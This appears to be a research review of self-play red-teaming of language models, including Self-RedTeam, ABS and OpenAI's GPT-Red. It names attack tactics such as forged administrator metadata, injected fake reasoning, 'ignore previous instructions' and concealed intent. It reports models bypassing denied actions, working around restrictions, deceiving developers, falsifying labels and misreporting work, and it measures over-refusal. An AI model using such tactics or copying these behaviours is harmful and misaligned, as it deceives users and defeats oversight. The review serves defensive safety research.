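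Attackers with their own weights also refuse, so sharing can't be the whole explanation. *MAGIC* reports that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests before any attack training, and uses example attacks to overcome this. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, an attacker that trains alone against a frozen defender also has to overcome refusals left by its earlier safety training. The Llama attacker in Self-RedTeam therefore probably refused often from the start, and the 25% may largely be refusals that training had not yet removed. Without a count of the untrained attacker's refusals, we can't tell how much sharing contributed.

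The Llama with its refusals removed is better evidence that refusing carries over from the defender role to the attacker role. Before self-play, it responded safely to only 1.4% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench. After the full method, it did so for 84.6% of them, and it also refused 7.21% of the time as an attacker. The attacker's reward discouraged these refusals. When the attacker refuses a harmful seed, the judge will normally label both the prompt and the answer harmless. If every reward has a value of 1, the attacker then gets −2, compared with 0 for a faithful attack that fails. The refusals most likely came from the defender's training, which rewarded refusing.

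The gap between 25.27% and 7.21% is a difference between two starting models, so it doesn't show what training did to either of them. Liu and colleagues, however, interpret the 7.21% as a sign that their training partly corrects Llama's habit.

So a trait can spread from one role to the other, even when the second role's rewards discourage it. That doesn't show that hostility would spread from the attacker to the defender. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse in all kinds of conversation, and the defender role gave it more practice at refusing under instructions that look like an ordinary chat. The attacker learns its habits in a much narrower context, under unusual instructions that few users would type. The defender also loses reward for harmful replies, which discourages open malice in ordinary use.

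That last protection has limits. The judge labels only harm and refusal, so the defender would not be penalized for an answer that was subtly slanted but otherwise harmless. The refusal counts also come entirely from the attacker role, so they don't measure whether the model's ordinary answers had become more manipulative.

### Over-refusal in the trained defender

A more plausible lasting effect on the defender is over-refusal. Users would notice it, because it affects how the model answers ordinary requests.

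Liu and colleagues measured it with harmless requests from WildJailbreak that resemble jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model answered. The last column is for a model trained only as a defender, with hidden reasoning but without the extra example answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Self-play, no hidden reasoning | Self-play, hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning and example answers | Defender-only |
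|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.2 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 52.8 | 85.2 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.2 | 47.0 | 91.8 | 80.6 | 94.4 |

Without hidden reasoning, both Llama models refused about half of these harmless requests. The ordinary Llama also gave harmful help on only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, so it seems to have learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. The effect was confined to elaborate prompts like these. On XSTest, a set of short harmless questions that sound dangerous, the same model answered 98.5%, up from 92.4% before training.

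Hidden reasoning raised Llama's compliance from 52.8% to 85.2%, and adding training on example answers raised it to 93.6%. Liu and colleagues credit the full increase to reasoning, which they say lets the model work out whether a suspicious request is really harmful. In the Llama without refusals, reasoning raised compliance from 47.0% to 91.8%, but adding the examples lowered it to 80.6%, so the examples don't reliably help.

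Self-play also produced more over-refusal than defender-only training in all five models, whether both methods used the example answers or neither did. With the examples, the Llama without refusals answered 89.4% of harmless prompts after defender-only training and 80.6% after self-play. The gap was sometimes small, such as half a percentage point for the ordinary Llama.

This could come from sharing weights, or equally from practice against disguised requests, which defender-only training lacks. Two results from outside Self-RedTeam suggest that it can happen without shared weights.

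*MAGIC* includes a control in which Qwen2.5 7B trained on plain harmful prompts with no attacker. After training, it answered 49.6% of the same kind of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%, but still answered 99.6% of XSTest's harmless requests. This is very close to the pattern in Llama without hidden reasoning. In *Reflections and Fragments*, where the roles had separate adapters, training raised refusals of harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak evaluation from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen3.6 and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma 4.

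Attacker refusals and over-refusal might both come from one general tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues compared the checkpoint whose attacker refused with the one whose attacker didn't. As defenders, the first answered 80.8% of the disguised harmless requests and the second 84.4%. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is only about half the standard deviation across eight checkpoints, so it could easily be chance.

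### Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps Self-RedTeam's game but gives each role its own adapter on a frozen base model. On each turn, the training code activates the adapter for the role being played. Each role's gradient updates only that role's adapter.

In the two-weight example, this gives each role its own pair of weights. The defender moves by (2, 1) and the attacker by (−1, −2), and each keeps its full gain of 0.5. The steps cannot cancel because they change different weights. The roles still affect each other through the text they exchange, since a better attacker gives the defender harder prompts to learn from.

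The experiments used the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with Self-RedTeam's prompts and judge. The largest configuration, rank-32 adapters on the 14B model, added 250 million parameters (about 2% of the total) and trained in five hours on three GPUs.

La Malfa and colleagues tested each attacker against the same untrained model, using 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged an attack successful if it drew substantive harmful help. The 3B attacker succeeded 35% of the time with ABS and 18% with Self-RedTeam. For the 7B attacker, the rates were 24% and 9%. Both gaps are nearly three standard errors wide, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

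The gap at 3B is partly due to a difference in basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's review of the transcripts, the Self-RedTeam attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack. At 7B its attacks were coherent, but they were more transparent than those from ABS and shorter, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for ABS.

La Malfa and colleagues also played each method's attackers against the other's defenders. ABS attackers beat Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam attackers beat ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive. But the ABS attackers had already done better against the untrained model, so much of the difference must come from the attackers. Relative to each attacker's success rate against the untrained model,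 Self-RedTeam defenders reduced successful attacks by 51% at 3B and 25% at 7B, and ABS defenders reduced them by 67% and 33%. ABS defenders still do better, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw success rates.

### Mixed results and collapses

On safety benchmarks, the advantage of separation shrinks as the models get larger. At 3B, ABS beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. At 7B it did better on three, worse on three and tied on one, and at 14B it did better on only two. The table shows five of the 14B results as attack success rates, the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules.

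| Benchmark | Before training | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| DAN | 64.7 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

The 14B model ended up slightly worse on plain requests than it started. If interference were seriously limiting the shared-weight defender, separation should have helped here too. Larger models may be better at keeping the roles apart through instructions alone, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that.

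ABS preserved general ability better than Self-RedTeam in the smaller models. The 3B model averaged 74.5% on five tests of reasoning and comprehension before training, 67.1% after Self-RedTeam and 73.8% after ABS. At 14B, the three scores were within half a point of each other.

The evidence that separation reduces over-refusal is weaker. La Malfa and colleagues attribute Self-RedTeam's lower compliance on XSTest's harmless questions to gradient collisions. At 3B, Self-RedTeam answered 93.2% of the 250 questions and ABS answered 95.2%, a difference of five questions. For ABS at 7B, they report 91.5% in one table, which would be an improvement on the base model, but 88.4% in two others, which would be just below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%.

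Training with adapters was also fragile. A 7B run with rank-32 adapters answered 90.4% of XSTest's harmless questions after 50 steps but only 3.2% after 100, by which point its attack success rate on WildJailbreak had reached 100%. La Malfa and colleagues report that a collapsed model typically prints only exclamation marks. They used a rank-16 run for the main 7B results and warn that larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures.

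Self-RedTeam was easier to transfer. Liu and colleagues moved it from Llama to Qwen without adjusting the learning rate, batch size or drift penalty. The adapters or their settings could have caused the collapses, so the collapses don't show that separating the roles is unstable. They still count against ABS as a ready replacement.

### Weaker attackers or more varied ones

La Malfa and colleagues claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker, but Liu and colleagues found that their shared-weight attacker was unusually inventive. Both can be true because they come from different comparisons.

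Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender. Training against the fixed defender also encouraged a kind of cheating, in which the attacker kept a high success rate but only about 60% of its prompts preserved the seed's harmful or harmless intent by the end of training. A changing defender appears to make attackers more varied and more faithful to the task.

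La Malfa and colleagues compared two attackers trained against changing defenders, one with shared weights and one with its own adapter. They mainly measured how often the attacks worked. The two attackers were much closer in variety. ABS attacks repeated fewer phrases at all three model sizes, but they were more varied only at 7B when measured by similarity in meaning.

An attacker could therefore gain variety from a changing opponent but lose strength by sharing weights with it. The evidence for the lost strength is less direct than the evidence for the variety, because giving the two roles separate weights is not the only way ABS differs from Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam updates every weight in the model, while ABS trains small adapters with its own learning rates and a drift penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.01. Any of these differences could affect how well the attacker writes.

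A fairer test would train one adapter for both roles and compare it with two separate adapters, keeping everything else the same. *Reflections and Fragments* doesn't provide this comparison either, because it trained no shared-weight attacker. Its separate attackers improved by 10 to 12 percentage points against untrained defenders on held-out goals from the training collection. On WildJailbreak, its Qwen attacker gained only 2.4 points, and the gain was not statistically significant at any of the three checkpoints tested.

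## Attackers trained as separate models, and what they learn

A developer can avoid interference between the roles by training the attacker as a separate model. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production GPT-5 model.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

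GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. An indirect injection appears in outside material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. A direct injection appears in a chat message and is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the rules of the company that runs a chatbot.

To make practice realistic, Wallace and colleagues turned ordinary agent training tasks, including web browsing, email and coding, into attack scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker may change one limited part of what the defender reads, such as a single search result, but not the user's instruction files or how a tool works.

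Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training code picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one defender.
2. It picks the place for the attack, usually the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory or send a private key to an outside address. The attacker also sees some context, such as the user's latest message.
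3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The code throws the trial runs away.
4. Programmed checks and judge models test whether the attack stays within the scenario's limits. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The code inserts the attack and restarts the defender from that point.
6. It scores the attacker on whether the malicious goal was achieved, and the defender on whether it resisted and finished the user's task.
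7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards don't have to be opposites. A defender that ignores the injection but fails to finish the user's task loses reward, even though the attacker gains none, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. Invalid attacks earn zero reward, so the attacker can't win by rewriting parts of the scenario that a real outsider wouldn't control.

The attacker tests each draft by writing it to a file and passing the file to a tool, which places the draft in the scenario and runs the defender. The tool returns the defender's actions, often with the probabilities the defender gave to its words, and feedback from judge models. The attacker can then edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues measured the tool's value by giving it to a model with no attack training. For the same number of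 queries, revising an attack step by step worked better than making independent attempts, especially when there were many queries.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The full method therefore uses many defenders with different strengths, so that one attack is unlikely to work on all of them. In an early run against nine frozen models, Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

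The full run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its defenders included GPT-5.5 and earlier models. It also included ordinary training tasks to preserve other abilities. GPT-5.5 could already write prompt injections when asked, so it is the baseline for judging what attack training changed.

### GPT-Red's record as an attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025 in which people wrote indirect prompt injections against AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. According to the announcement of Wallace and colleagues' work, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

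The query tool explains part of this gap. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without testing them, it did about as well as the humans. It improved a good deal with the tool, and GPT-Red, which also had the tool, did better still. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers in Slack, sets prices and orders stock. The testers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three against the real agent. It invented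 metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The test covered only one system, and few outside attackers would have such a close simulation of their target.

A test on a coding agent better shows what the training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make the agent leak data in ten new scenarios. Both models could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next, unlike in the set-up GPT-Red had trained in. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

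### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model. It had already trained earlier production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper by Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. GPT-5.1 is the safest model to compare with because it came before both.

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 failed in each test.

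| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out environments | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's own reasoning | 4.1% (GPT-5.1: 94.8%) |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and domains left out of training | Between 11% and 50% |

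The human attacks produced one apparent success, which turned out to be a grading error when checked manually. The last row is high partly because Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

The 0.05% is an average over single attempts. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

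GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks and many of the tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to its style of attack. The human attacks avoid this problem, but their writers had not adapted them to GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red could adapt by querying GPT-5.6, but it had not trained against that model. These figures therefore don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

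### Four other designs

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender fully complies with a harmful request or politely deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

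AdvGame's judge also compares outputs instead of scoring them. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the judge decides which was more successful at drawing the response the attacker wanted. A version that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that keeps it. The judge likewise picks the better of two replies from the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models make such comparisons more reliably than they assign scores.

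AdvGame cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests from 69.6% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. With Self-RedTeam, the rate was 41.1% on the same test. Little of this advantage can be credited to separate weights alone. When Paulus and colleagues replaced the comparisons with scores, AdvGame's rate rose to 30.8%. It rose to 49.5% when they generated the training text with the current models instead of a running average of recent ones. Separate weights also didn't prevent over-refusal. The Llama defender answered 98.8% of disguised harmless requests before training and 69.9% afterwards.

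In *MAGIC*, the attacker first trains on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, then swaps turns with the defender every 15 steps. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate on the disguised requests in WildGuardTest fell from 36.5% to 2.3%.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train the judge as a third model because they doubt that a fixed judge can stay reliable as the attacker and defender change. Its training labels come from a majority vote among several other models. The judge gives the defender −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and useful, so constant refusal is no longer the best policy. The success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the benchmark JailBreakBench. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The 14B judge labelled 98.2% of test replies correctly by the end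 of training, but the 4B judge labelled only 56.2% correctly, which would make its rewards noisy.

In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes a whole task for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. The defender tries each task several times. Each attempt earns +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score.

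A task on which every attempt fails earns the attacker the most but teaches the defender nothing, because no attempt is better than another. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply each task's effect on both models by

w = 1 + λ · (σ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

where σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, σ̄ is the average standard deviation over tasks from the same seed, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, four attempts that earn 2, 2, −2 and −2 have a standard deviation of 2, and four that all earn −2 have a standard deviation of 0. If these are the only two tasks, the mixed one gets a weight of 1 + λ and the hopeless one 1 − λ. On Agent-SafetyBench, a test of safe behaviour by agents, the full method lowered Qwen3 8B's attack success rate from 49.1% to 17.8%.

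### What training the attacker adds

Self-RedTeam's experiments lacked a control in which the defender trains on a frozen attacker's output. Three of the newer studies include one. The table gives the success rate of attacks against each defender, in percent. For Wang and colleagues, it uses the version without task weighting, so the two columns differ only in whether the attacker learned.

| Study and benchmark | Before training | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
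|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| *MAGIC*, WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 12.7 | 19.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training against a frozen attacker. An attacker that kept learning improved resistance further in two of the studies. In *MAGIC*, it reduced resistance but left the defender more useful, answering 94.5% of XSTest's harmless questions compared with 81.2% after training with a frozen attacker. In smaller experiments at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues also found that training with a learning attacker made the defender robust faster, and more robust in the end, than training with frozen attackers did.

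### Behaviours that earn reward

Training rewards the attacker for text that makes another model fail, not for hostility itself, and certain kinds of behaviour repeatedly produce such text.

One attack GPT-Red learned is impersonating a trusted source. A prompt injection works when the target treats untrusted text as if it came from someone with authority. Early in training, GPT-Red told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it wrote text that resembled the defender's private reasoning and cited an invented policy, and the defender continued from this text as if the defender had written it. The false administrator in the vending machine test is another example. GPT-Red also learned to produce images, including a realistic shop receipt that contained a malicious address.

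Concealing intent earns reward for similar reasons. AdvGame rewards the attacker for making a harmful request pass as a harmless one. In OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and a filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. The attacker therefore has to look like an ordinary user while seeking a harmful answer.

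In *MAGIC*, the attacker learned concealment before reinforcement learning began. It was trained to reproduce example attacks along with first-person reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each one. Gemini was instructed to consider whether the original request would reveal a malicious purpose, then choose words that avoid detection. During reinforcement learning, the attacker combined tactics, such as a fictional role and a translation, in ways its examples had not shown.

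The query tool makes repeated probing worthwhile. In one test, GPT-Red found a secret PIN that the defender had to protect by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and ruling some out. GPT-Red also tended to use the tool more than GPT-5.5 did.

Attackers also learn to exploit the grader. Wallace and colleagues describe short attacks that exploit ambiguity in a rule or in the code that checks it. For example, if a rule bans unusual symbols, the attacker might ask for a reply in a language whose normal characters the code counts as banned. The grader then records a failure, although most people would say the defender did nothing wrong. For jailbreaks, OpenAI blocks one such trick by rejecting attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form.

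AdvGame's experiments may show the same problem. Paulus and colleagues logged rewards on validation prompts only to monitor training. When the judge gave scores instead of comparisons, these rewards looked better for both attacker and defender, but the defender did worse on the benchmarks. The researchers think this supports the view that models can exploit scores more easily, but they note that different judges produced the two sets of rewards.

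Obedience explains exploiting the grader less well than it explains impersonation, concealment and probing. Those three behaviours serve the goal in the attacker's instructions, whereas an attacker that exploits the grader is scored as successful without producing the real failure the developer wanted.

### Transfer to new goals and targets

The clearest test of transfer to new goals comes from NVIDIA. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary chat model with its safety training intact, to attack a fixed target. They took the attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, and kept some of them out of training.

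A larger model wrote examples of each goal, ways to disguise it and a rubric for judging success. The attacker earned a low reward for output that contained no readable attack, slightly more for a readable attack that failed, and a high reward for one that worked. After training, it wrote more effective attacks than the original Qwen3 8B for both the goals it had practised and new ones. Success on the new goals was measured with garak's own detectors. The attacker had never trained against those detectors, so exploiting the training judge can't explain the improvement.

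Safety training therefore does not reliably prevent a model from being trained into a general attacker. Llama's refusals hindered earlier experiments, but that problem was specific to the model and prompts used. Qwen3 8B could already write some effective attacks when asked, and reinforcement learning built on that ability.

An attacker's skill also transfers, to differing degrees, to models it wasn't trained against. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only against Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 55.8% to 92.6% against the original Qwen3 8B, from 43.7% to 80.7% against the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

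Paulus and colleagues gave AdvGame's attacker ten tries at each request in HarmBench, which it had not trained on. Against the original Qwen2.5 7B, at least one try worked on 55.6% of requests. Two established methods that refine each attack against the target succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8%, and a third, which also needs access to the target's weights, succeeded on 61.6%. AdvGame's attacker had learned in training to write attacks that could work without this refinement.

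GPT-Red's behaviours also carried over to new situations. It impersonated an administrator to an agent that was absent from its training, and it probed the coding agent effectively in an unfamiliar set-up. It seems to transfer better when it can query its target than when its existing attacks are reused, since attacks it found against one of the nine frozen models sometimes failed on the others.

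### Collapse onto one tactic

*Learning to Attack and Defend* reported that attackers lost variety while training against a defender that was also learning. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) reproduced the effect and tracked it update by update.

The experiment used a Qwen2.5 14B attacker and a smaller Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, as the defender. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, with no reward for variety. After each update, Tava measured the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same harmful request and divided it by the average before training. A result of 0.75 means the attacks had lost a quarter of their variety.

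In two of the three runs, variety rose at first, to as much as 1.66. By the end of training it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three, a loss of 37% to 39%. The attacker's first attempt worked on at most 4% of requests at the start of training and on 58% to 85% at the end. Some of the measured loss of variety may be due to attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

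The successful attacks also shifted towards a single family, in which the attacker presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes belonged to this family, compared with 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. But its share at the last update varied, at 79%, 63% and 32% in the three runs. The attacker in the 32% run lost about as much variety as the others, though its successes were still spread over four families.

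An example shows how a reward for success alone can have this effect. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one request, eight that use a fictional frame and eight that ask for the material in another format. Three of the fictional attacks and one of the format attacks work. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The advantages sum to +2.3 for the fictional attacks and −2.3 for the format attacks. Training therefore makes the format attacks rarer, even though one of them exposed a real weakness.

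However, Tava ran only one kind of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward, the learning defender or something else caused the narrowing. Tan and colleagues offer a better comparison because they trained attackers with and without a defender and judge that also learned, and with and without a penalty for repetition. They tested the attackers on Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron Nano 8B, and Llama was much harder to break.

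| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B (%) | Success against Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Learning opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

The attacker with neither safeguard had collapsed onto fixed templates. It hardly ever succeeded against the stronger model, though it would have looked like the best of the four if tested only on the weaker one.

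Opponents that learned preserved most of the variety in attacks in Tan and colleagues' study, but not in Tava's runs. One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues rewarded their attacker for success against several families of model at once. Using several targets also made their attacker more successful against all three models in a separate test. OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red is consistent with this explanation, since its early attackers narrowed their range of attacks when they faced a single learning defender. However, Tan's and Tava's studies measure variety differently, and neither separates the effect of having several opponents from the effect of having opponents that change.

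### What transfer says about disposition

All of these results come from models that were asked to attack, so they show how far the skill extends but not whether the models also acquired a disposition to attack.

Padmakumar and colleagues' result has two possible explanations. Attack training may have made Qwen3 8B more willing to cause harm in general, or it may have made the model better at a task it would already do on request. Asking the model plain harmful questions in an ordinary chat, before and after the training, would help distinguish between them.

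Paulus and colleagues use separate weights in AdvGame because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This comes close to treating skill and disposition as the same thing. The argument holds if "unsafe" covers anything harmful that a prompt can draw out, since writing an attack on request is itself harmful help. But it doesn't follow that the model would mislead a user who hadn't asked for anything harmful. Tan and colleagues expect that training one model in every role would weaken its safe behaviour as a defender, but they leave the question to future work.

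An attacker that has converged on one tactic against one target has learned a narrow habit tied to that situation. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for deceiving many models, through many kinds of tools and for many goals, so its habit of deceiving could be less tied to any particular situation. GPT-Red was always assigned an attack goal, however, so the habit could still be tied to having one. It also followed general guidance about which strategies to use, so its instructions still had considerable control over how it attacked.

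Any such disposition would belong to GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps separate from its deployed models. GPT-5.6 encountered GPT-Red's attacks only as a defender. A direct test would give GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ordinary task in which a false claim of authority would help, such as getting a refund from another company's agent, without mentioning attacks. If GPT-Red made such claims more often than GPT-5.5, that would be evidence of a disposition.

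## Whether attack training changes behaviour outside the role

Carry-over occurs when a model shows behaviour outside the attacker role that it learned inside it. A direct test would give a trained attacker ordinary tasks without its attack instructions and look for hostility, manipulation or dishonesty. The best-known papers on trained attackers don't report such a test, though someone may have run one. Paulus and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues judged their attackers by how well the attacks worked. Wallace and colleagues added honesty tasks from OpenAI's standard training to GPT-Red's training, which might have kept a dishonest habit from spreading, but they don't report how honest GPT-Red was afterwards.

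### What Self-RedTeam's benchmarks measured

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour outside the role when they ran TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, without the game's instructions. The table extends the earlier figures to four models and gives the percentage of the 817 questions each answered correctly. "Examples" means training included the ordinary example answers.

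| Starting model | Before training | Defender-only | Self-play | Defender-only, examples | Self-play, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.6 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

The 14B model's score fell by about five questions after self-play with the examples and rose by the same amount without them. Scores after self-play and defender-only training never differ by more than half a percentage point, or about four questions, so practice at attacking made no visible difference on this test.

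But TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model will mislead someone when it has a reason to. An attacker that had learned to invent respectable purposes for its requests could still recognise common myths as false, and so score as well as it did before attack training.

The safety benchmarks mostly measure refusal, so they provide even less evidence about hostility. They also may not have tested the models outside the role. Liu and colleagues' scoring code separated each model's reasoning from its answer, which suggests that they ran these tests in the defender's format.

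The study's attacker-only model would have been ideal for a direct test, because it had no defender training that could offset or hide a change in behaviour. Liu and colleagues analysed its attacks but left it out of their benchmark tables.

### Alignment tests on models that trained as defenders

OpenAI tests its released models for misaligned behaviour much more thoroughly than it tests GPT-Red. The system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, includes forecasts of misbehaviour based on simulated ChatGPT and internal traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests of whether a model respects restrictions and tells users the truth. OpenAI trained both models to resist attacks like GPT-Red's, so these results can only show how a model behaves after that training. They don't cover GPT-Red, which was trained to write the attacks.

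The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in deployment. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model misbehaved.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety monitor had denied | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
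| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |

In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, Sol also misreported its work four times as often as Astra. Astra continued the GPT-Red approach, so this comparison shows no sign that more training against attackers makes a defender steadily worse. But OpenAI changed much else between the two models, from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, and those changes could mask any effect of the attacks, good or bad.

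Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found behaviour that looks more like an attacker's. They gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Astra sometimes targeted open-source projects outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for them, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. It did this in 60 of 499 trials when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

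Astra used impersonation and concealment, though OpenAI never describes training it to write prompt injections. But Astra is also a highly capable hacking model and had a hacking task to finish, so these tactics may not have come from the attacks it read. The institute adds that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but can't yet say how much this affected what Astra did.

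Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction. Low rates from an attacker tested outside its role would be hard to interpret for the same reason, perhaps even harder, because its training consists of working out how other models respond to tests.

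### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to this mechanism, because they train a model on one narrow bad behaviour and then test it on other tasks. In the original study, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw.

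In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and declared that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that about 20% of answers on unrelated tasks were misaligned, up from 0% before training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

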